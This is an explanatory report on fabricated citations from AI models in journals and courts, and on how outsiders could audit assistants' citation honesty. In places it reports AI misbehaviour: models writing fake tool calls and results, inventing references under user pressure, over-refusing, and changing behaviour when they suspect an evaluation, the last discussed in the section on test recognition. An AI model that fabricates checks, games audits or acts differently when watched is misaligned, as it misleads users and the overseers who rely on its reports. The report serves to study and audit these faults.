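Invented references that end up in papers make later checks harder. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. A leaflet writer who searched for the title of an invented paper might find an entry for it and stop checking. The researchers' method has the same weakness, since it accepts a title as real if several papers cite it. A user should therefore look for the paper itself, or at least its abstract.

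### Invented judgments in court

Courts provide better evidence of how particular errors happened, because the other side has a reason to look up every case and a judge may demand an explanation. On October 29, 2026, the High Court in London gave judgment in a matter where a senior prosecutor had relied on a nonexistent case when deciding to continue prosecuting a child. The prosecutor's written record of the decision cites *R v J*, supposedly from 2024, three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the prosecutor compiled the record in April, and a more senior colleague confirmed the decision six days later. The child's lawyers found that the case did not exist after the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the record in October.

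*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the prosecutor said she had meant a real judgment from 2009. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error made no difference to the outcome. The judges didn't say how the citation arose, but *The Guardian* understands that it came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have asked an assistant for a source.

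The service says its staff were already required to review anything AI produces, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the *Guardian* report. After the incident, the service reminded them to take case law only from reliable legal sources.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, runs the most widely cited tracker of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It listed 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. The fourth quarter has 117 so far and would end at about 200 at the same pace.

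Charlotin credits the decline largely to better models and tools, and says that there aren't many cases "all things considered". Part of the decline may be due to delays in recording cases. The tracker grew by 1,644 cases in a little over eleven months, but the quarterly figures add up to only 1,390, so roughly 250 of the additions must date from before 2026. Recent quarters may also grow as more cases come to light. Several years of embarrassing headlines have also given lawyers reason to check their sources. The scientific audits show no such decline, but they end in August 2025 and February 2026, so they would miss any later decline in journals.

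On November 20, 2026, the Tenth Circuit adopted a rule for filings that use AI. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, explains that from the start of 2027 the court can respond to a violation by disregarding the affected issue, striking the document or dismissing the appeal. It can also impose a fine or make the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees.

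Other courts already had similar requirements. One judge's order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, requires people who use AI in drafting to certify that every citation refers to a real authority. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* makes a person responsible for verifying any text that AI produced.

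Critics of such rules argue that lawyers already have to check their citations. The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers made that objection, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. The Tenth Circuit could already punish violations without a new rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), it ruled against a woman who was representing herself and added that it would otherwise have dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing AI. The new rule's main advantage is probably that having to sign a statement about checking reminds people to check while there is still time.

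### Where a false reference came from

There is strong evidence that language models caused most of the rise in invented references in scientific papers. The rise followed the spread of the models, and on arXiv it was larger in fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). But this evidence can't establish where any particular reference came from.

In early December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. The lawyer couldn't explain them and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court didn't determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a public tracker of AI failures still listed generative AI as the system involved. By contrast, the barrister Matthew Lee warns in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that a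 case's inclusion doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

Some invented references come from people. CIDRAP mentions signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, 11 papers with the same two core authors contained 15 fabricated references in total. Paper mills may also use language models, so human and AI fabrication can overlap.

A model can introduce false references even when nobody asks it for a source. Naddaf and Quill note that authors in a hurry may use a model only to format their reference lists, unaware that it can reword titles, change DOIs or add entries. Training a model to decline requests for sources would not prevent these errors.

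A printed reference also doesn't show which model supplied it or whether that model had a search tool. An invented reference looks the same in print whether the assistant gave it confidently or wrote "from memory, and I haven't checked this" and the user deleted the warning. The audits therefore can't show whether warnings work, or whether unverified leads do more harm than confident references.

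They also record only failures. A real paper that a user found through a model looks like any other reference, and a false lead that the user checked and dropped does not appear. This makes it impossible to calculate a model's error rate from published papers. In the test of 26 models, more than half of the responses named a nonexistent paper, while the excess in PubMed Central is about one reference in 370. Some of that difference comes from authors catching the mistake, but some also comes from authors finding references without AI or using models that could search.

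### Who should have checked

Courts and journals hold the person who submits a document responsible for its references. The Nebraska court repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. A commentary on the *Lancet* audit asked authors to take responsibility for the entire manuscript, including the references. This is reasonable, because the user decides what to submit and can open a database that a closed-book assistant can't. Users would also have less reason to check if they could blame the software.

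A user's failure to check a source doesn't excuse the developer. The prosecutor should have looked up *R v J*, but if an AI answer presented it as a real judgment, the company behind that answer also did something wrong. Developers can foresee that many users won't check. A general notice that AI can make mistakes may help a company deflect blame, but users can't tell from it which detail to doubt.

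It is fair to divide responsibility according to who can prevent each error most easily. An assistant can leave out details it would have to guess and avoid claiming checks it didn't make. Only the user can open the 2000 trial and confirm that it supports the sentence in the leaflet, unless the assistant has a search tool, in which case the assistant should do much more of the checking.

This division is hardest on people who don't know how to check. In Lee's provisional count of 100 British entries, 64 per cent involved people without a lawyer and 18 per cent involved lawyers or their firms, though Lee cautions that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. Inexperience seems to matter in science too. On arXiv, papers with invented references had senior authors with 62 per cent fewer earlier publications than the senior authors on comparable papers. "Please verify this" does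 little for someone who has never looked up a judgment. The assistant should tell them where to look and what a supporting judgment would have to decide, and should be slower to offer them a doubtful case name.

The leaflet's editor has some responsibility too. An editor who insists on a reference but never opens it encourages the writer to supply one that only looks right, just as rewarding well-formed references encourages a model to do the same. If the editor asked for the passage that supports the sentence, the writer would need only a few minutes to look for it, and would not find one in the Marchetti paper because the paper doesn't exist.

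## How compliance could be audited

To find out whether an assistant follows its developer's rules, an outsider has to send it requests and score the replies. Published papers and court filings can't show this.

### Four kinds of request

An auditor needs requests for which the right reply is known in advance. Four kinds would cover most of what the rules ask for:

- **A well-known source exists.** The user wants a reference for the double-helix structure of DNA, and Watson and Crick's 1953 paper will do.
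- **An obscure source exists.** The user wants support for the leaflet's sentence about the seventh day, which the 2000 trial provides.
- **No source exists.** The user wants support for a claim that nobody has studied. Naboulsi's searches of four databases are a reasonable model for finding such claims.
- **The user keeps insisting.** These conversations take their subjects from the other three groups. Whatever the assistant replies, the user answers twice that the editor needs a full reference.

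The insistent user should follow a fixed script, so that the auditor can compare the first and last replies in each conversation and see what the pressure changed. Each request should run once with a search tool and once without, because the best reply is different:

| Request | Best reply without search | Best reply with search |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known source | The reference, from memory | The reference, copied from its record |
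| Obscure source | A lead without guessed details, or search directions | The reference, or an accurate account of a failed search |
| No source | An admission that it knows of none | What it searched for, and that it found no match |
| Insistent user | The same as before the pressure | The same as before the pressure |

If the audit included only "no source" requests, a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. The well-known cases reveal this behavior, because a model should remember the DNA paper well enough to name it.

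Requests for famous papers aren't enough by themselves, since a model could learn to cite a few hundred of them and refuse all other requests. Testing with obscure papers exposes this. A model without search may be right not to write out a full reference to the grapefruit trial, so the auditor has to count bare refusals separately from responses that offer leads or search directions. A bare refusal is over-refusal if the model can search.

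The audit should also include some ordinary questions that don't mention sources. Naser put these questions to ten models and found no formal citations in 3,030 replies. Naboulsi, however, found fabricated references in about a third of answers to a neutral prompt. Naser's software may have missed informal mentions, because it counted a citation only if it had at least two of three features: an author and year, a journal or conference name, and a DOI or volume and page numbers.

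### Six scores for each reply

| Score | How to decide it |
|---|---|
| Existence | Search for the title in several databases |
| Details | Compare every field with the work's record |
| Support | Read the work against the user's exact sentence |
| Disclosure of uncertainty | See whether the warnings are next to the details that are wrong |
| Claims to have checked | Compare them with the log of tool use |
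| Usefulness of the alternative | Have someone follow the lead or directions for a fixed time |

The auditor should publish these scores separately. A single total would hide the choice of penalties, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

To score disclosure, the auditor should compare the error rates of details with and without a warning instead of counting warnings. If 40 per cent of the details with a warning are wrong and only 5 per cent of those without one are, the warnings help the user decide what to check. They don't help with this if both figures are 20 per cent.

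Tool logs are harder to get because outsiders can't normally see them in a consumer app. But many developers also sell access to their models through a programming interface, where the auditor can supply the search tool and keep the log. If the model searched but none of the text it retrieved contains the page numbers in its reference, those numbers came from memory. The auditor can also make the tool return an error and check whether the reply mentions the error.

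### How software decides that a paper exists

Nobody can look up thousands of references by hand, so most audits start with software. It splits each reference into title, authors, journal and year, searches one or more databases, and scores the closest record. Naser gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The title score depends on the number of distinct words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in both titles combined. A total of 80 or more is a confirmed match, 65 to 79 is probable, and anything lower counts as hallucinated.

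The hedged reference to the grapefruit trial would fail this test. It gives the title as "Duration of effect of grapefruit juice on simvastatin", but the real title has "the pharmacokinetics of the CYP3A4 substrate" before the last word. The two titles share seven of their eleven distinct words, which is worth 38 points, and the year adds 20. The reference lists no authors, so if the software gives nothing for a missing field, the total is 58 and a real paper counts as hallucinated. A reference with the exact title, the right year and three invented authors scores 80 and counts as confirmed.

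*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference checker on the website AtomGPT. The checker gives 60 per cent of the weight to the title, 25 to the authors and 15 to the journal, and ignores the year. If a reference names no authors, the checker uses the title's score in their place, so leaving authors out lowers the score less than inventing them. A reference with the right title and journal but invented authors scores 75, which the checker labels "partial".

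Neither formula includes the identifier, so the auditor has to check separately that it leads to the right record.

Searching several databases helps because each is missing some papers. Naser used three, while the AtomGPT checker uses only Semantic Scholar. That service limits how many searches a user can make, and when it is overloaded a search sometimes returns nothing, so a real paper scores zero. Software should therefore repeat failed searches and record any that still fail as unresolved.

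The Lancet audit's software was right about 91 per cent of the references it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many faulty references it missed, so an auditor should also check a sample of those that passed.

### Correcting a count for the checker's errors

Naser's results show how easily a correction can go wrong. Of the 6,834 references from Claude Haiku 4.5, 56.8 per cent lacked a confirmed match. In Naser's validation, 8 of 75 references labeled hallucinated, or 10.7 per cent, were real. If that error rate applied to the whole 56.8 per cent, the corrected figure would be about 50.7 per cent.

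But it doesn't apply to the whole figure. The 75 came only from references that scored below 65, while the 56.8 per cent also includes the probable matches, most of which were real. Each group needs its own correction:

| Score | References | Not confirmed as real in the validation sample | Estimated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 2,949 | 0 of 75 | 0 |
| 65 to 79 | 2,326 | 4 of 75 | 124 |
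| Below 65 | 1,559 | 67 of 75 | 1,393 |

The total is about 1,517 false references, or 22 per cent, which is less than half the published rate.

This figure is rough too. The samples covered all ten models, and the errors for Haiku 4.5 may differ. With 8 real references in a sample of only 75, the true share could be from about 5 to 20 per cent. The AI model that validated the references could also answer "plausible but unverifiable", so some of the other 67 may be real.

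The cutoff also changes the models' rankings. When Naser counted probable matches as real, Llama 4 Maverick rose from fourth place to second and Kimi K2.5 fell from sixth to tenth. An auditor should publish results for more than one cutoff, especially if a company's reputation depends on the ranking.

### How good the detection tools are

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built a more elaborate checker called CiteTracer. It searches its memory of verified papers, then follows any links in the reference, then searches eight scholarly sources and finally the web, stopping as soon as it can confirm the reference. Fixed rules compare the fields, and AI models handle only the cases that the rules can't settle. CiteTracer has a third verdict, "potential", for references that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts.

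Li and colleagues tested it on real references, most of the faulty ones having a single altered field. These are some of the results when each checker received the references as structured text:

| Checker | Faulty references passed as real (of 1,156) | Real references called hallucinated (of 1,023) |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 2 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 448 | 26 |
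| Hallucinator | 873 | 31 |

CiteTracer gave the right detailed diagnosis for 97.1 per cent of the benchmark. The same team designed the tool and the benchmark, which probably helped its score. Hallucinator, an open tool, classifies references by their title and authors, but 758 of the 1,156 errors were in other fields, so it had little chance of catching them. It may do much better on references that are entirely invented.

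CiteTracer was tested on 957 references that two conferences had already rejected as fabricated. It labeled 929 as hallucinated, 28 as "potential", and none as real. The AtomGPT checker did less well on 100 known fakes from papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. It labeled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial, and 6 as verified.

A test that contains only fakes can't measure how often a tool wrongly flags real references, as Neralla and colleagues acknowledge. A tool that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. Their test does show why checking titles alone fails. The 28 "partial" fakes had an average title similarity of 93.6 out of 100 with a real paper, but an average author similarity of only 8.1. Judged by title, many of them would count as corrupted references rather than fabricated ones.

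According to Li and colleagues, the CiteAudit benchmark tests only whether a reference is judged real or fake, so its scores aren't directly comparable with CiteTracer's. Another tool, CheckIfExist, checks references against several databases, but Neralla and colleagues note that it was released without test results on an external set of fake references.

Naser's classifier needs no database because it classifies a reference only by its wording. When Naser trained it on nine models and tested it on the tenth, its score averaged 0.834, where 0.5 is guessing, but ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. It could help an auditor choose which references to look up first, but it's too unreliable to audit a new model on its own.

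False alarms matter more as assistants improve. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 references, 100 of them false, and the checker makes errors at the same rates as CiteTracer in the table. It will catch nearly all of the 100, but it will also flag about 329 of the 9,900 real ones. The apparent rate of false references will be 4.3 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent, and fewer than one in four flagged references will be false.

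If the error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them. Let s be the share of false references that the checker flags, f the share of real ones that it flags, and o the share of all references that it flags. The true rate is

(o − f) / (s − f)

When o is close to f, a small error in f changes the answer a lot. With a good assistant, it is safer for a person to look up every flagged reference, and there should be few enough for that to be practical.

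### How many requests are enough

Suppose the auditor sends 300 requests and finds no invented references. If the true rate of invention is p and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1 per cent, that chance is just under 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 requests with no invented references.

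The 1 per cent limit applies only to the mixture of requests in the audit. If the 300 conversations are divided equally among the four kinds of request, each kind has 75, and a clean result for one kind supports only a rate below about 4 per cent. To support a rate below 1 per cent for every kind, both with and without search, the auditor needs 2,400 conversations.

Refusals also affect the result. If the assistant declined 200 of the 300 requests, the audit shows that fewer than 1 per cent of such requests lead to an invented reference, but only that fewer than about 3 per cent of the references the assistant gives are invented.

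Comparing two assistants takes far more requests. The auditor would need to send about 2,300 to each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1 and 2 per cent.

All these figures assume that each request gives new information. Ten versions of the question about grapefruit juice and simvastatin mostly test the same memory. If the assistant happens to know the 2000 trial well, it may answer all ten correctly and still invent papers about other drugs. A standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of requests per subject and r is how strongly results on one subject go together, from 0 to 1. For 30 subjects with ten requests each and no inventions:

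| r | Equivalent independent requests | Rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | Below 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | Below 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | Below 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | Below 9.5% |

An auditor who finds no inventions can't estimate r for them. Using 300 different subjects avoids the problem. Existing research calls for the same caution. The biomedical test of 26 models had 24,518 responses but drew them from only 69 passages, so it is better evidence of how models differ on those passages than of how they differ across biomedicine in general.

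### What system cards report

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card describing the model's safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists tests of factual hallucinations, false premises and "input hallucination", along with MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

The input tests are the most relevant to references. Some prompts mention an attachment that isn't there, and others call for a tool that the model doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 93.8 per cent of the missing-context prompts and 84.8 per cent of the missing-tool prompts. On the missing-tool prompts, the figure was 26.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote out fake tool calls and fake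 results. A model that does this when asked to check PubMed would be falsely claiming to have checked.

In the false-premise test, Mythos Preview was honest 80.0 per cent of the time, up from 76.0 per cent for Opus 4.6. An auditor could adapt this test by asking for a source showing that the grapefruit effect is gone by the next day, a claim the 2000 trial contradicts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations in conversations where users had flagged a problem. It also has a test for deceptive interactions with users, "Broken Search Tool", which apparently checks whether the model admits that a search failed. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes the same test and another called "Blocker Deception", which seems to be about honesty when something prevents the model from finishing a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published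 on November 17, also includes "Blocker Deception".

None of these tests measures citations directly, although the conversations that users flagged may include some. They also can't show whether a model gives a real reference with the wrong authors, or cites a real paper that doesn't support the claim. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, includes a comment on the second problem. As Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the card describes the model "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance" in an exercise where teams of experts used it on biology problems. That observation is useful, but it doesn't provide a rate to compare with the next model's.

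### Models that recognize a test

An audit is misleading if the assistant behaves better when it suspects it is being audited. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

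A model may suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for cases where suspicion did change behavior by examining the model's internal state during a set of automated tests. The evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Other results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 and also says significantly more often that it may be in a test. Some of the improvement could come from the model behaving differently when it suspects a test, though nothing shows that it does.

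Models recognizing that they are being tested is probably a smaller problem for references than for dangerous behavior, because a request for a source looks like thousands of others, while a scenario that tempts a model to escape its controls stands out. A model that recognized a test could decline more, add more warnings or avoid false claims to have checked, but it couldn't supply details it doesn't remember, such as who wrote up the 2000 trial. Scores for correct details from memory are therefore harder to inflate than scores for honesty.

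Realistic prompts reduce the risk. The auditor should write prompts in ordinary language, include the small details and typing errors of real requests, and avoid sending hundreds of requests in the same format.

### Secret prompts and weak judges

Once a test is public, a developer can train a model on it, deliberately or by collecting it from the web with other text. The model may then give excellent answers about the 2000 trial but do no better than before on other papers. An auditor should publish the method and a few example prompts but keep the rest private. The auditor should also write new prompts for each round, because the developer receives every prompt sent to its model.

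Keeping the prompts secret makes the audit harder for others to check. The auditor can help by publishing a hash of the full prompt file before the audit starts, using an algorithm more secure than MD5. When the auditor later releases the prompts, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody changed them.

AI judges can also make scoring errors. In the test by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 39 per cent of the faulty references, even though its only task was to judge whether references were correct. A single general judge can also do worse than several specialized ones. CiteTracer's score for identifying uncertain references fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100 when the researchers replaced its three specialized judges with one general judge that had the same evidence.

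The auditor should use fixed rules wherever they are sufficient and hide the assistant's name from the judge. The auditor can measure the judge's error rates during the audit by mixing in some references known to be real and others known to be false. People should check a random sample of every kind of verdict, including references the judge passed, and should do most of the scoring of whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

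### Samples of real conversations

Real conversations avoid several of these problems, because the users aren't testing anything and their requests are new. Developers already use them to evaluate models. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*, OpenAI compared two models on de-identified ChatGPT queries and found that responses with errors were 30 per cent less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with its predecessor. This relative figure doesn't show how common the errors were.

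To estimate an error rate, an auditor needs a random sample of all conversations in which someone asked for a source. Conversations that users flagged are useful for finding faults, but they can't give that rate because people flag only what they notice, and they are less likely to notice an invented reference that looks right than an obviously wrong answer.

Removing names doesn't fully protect users, because a question about an unpublished thesis or a rare disease can identify the person who asked it. It would be safer for the developer to run the auditor's software on its own computers and release only totals, such as the number of references given, references with no match, and claimed searches that don't appear in the tool logs. The auditor could hold some ordinary conversations with the assistant beforehand, identify the errors in its replies, and then ask how many of those errors the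 software found. This check would still depend on the developer cooperating and not knowing which conversations were the auditor's.

Real conversations can't replace the designed requests, because nobody knows in advance whether a suitable source exists. If an assistant declines, the auditor can't tell from the sample alone whether it was right to. But the auditor can compare results from the two. If the assistant invents references in 1 per cent of the audit's conversations and 5 per cent of similar real ones, either it behaves differently under test or the audit's requests are too easy. OpenAI later added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A random sample of real requests is the most direct way to find failures that a designed test has missed.
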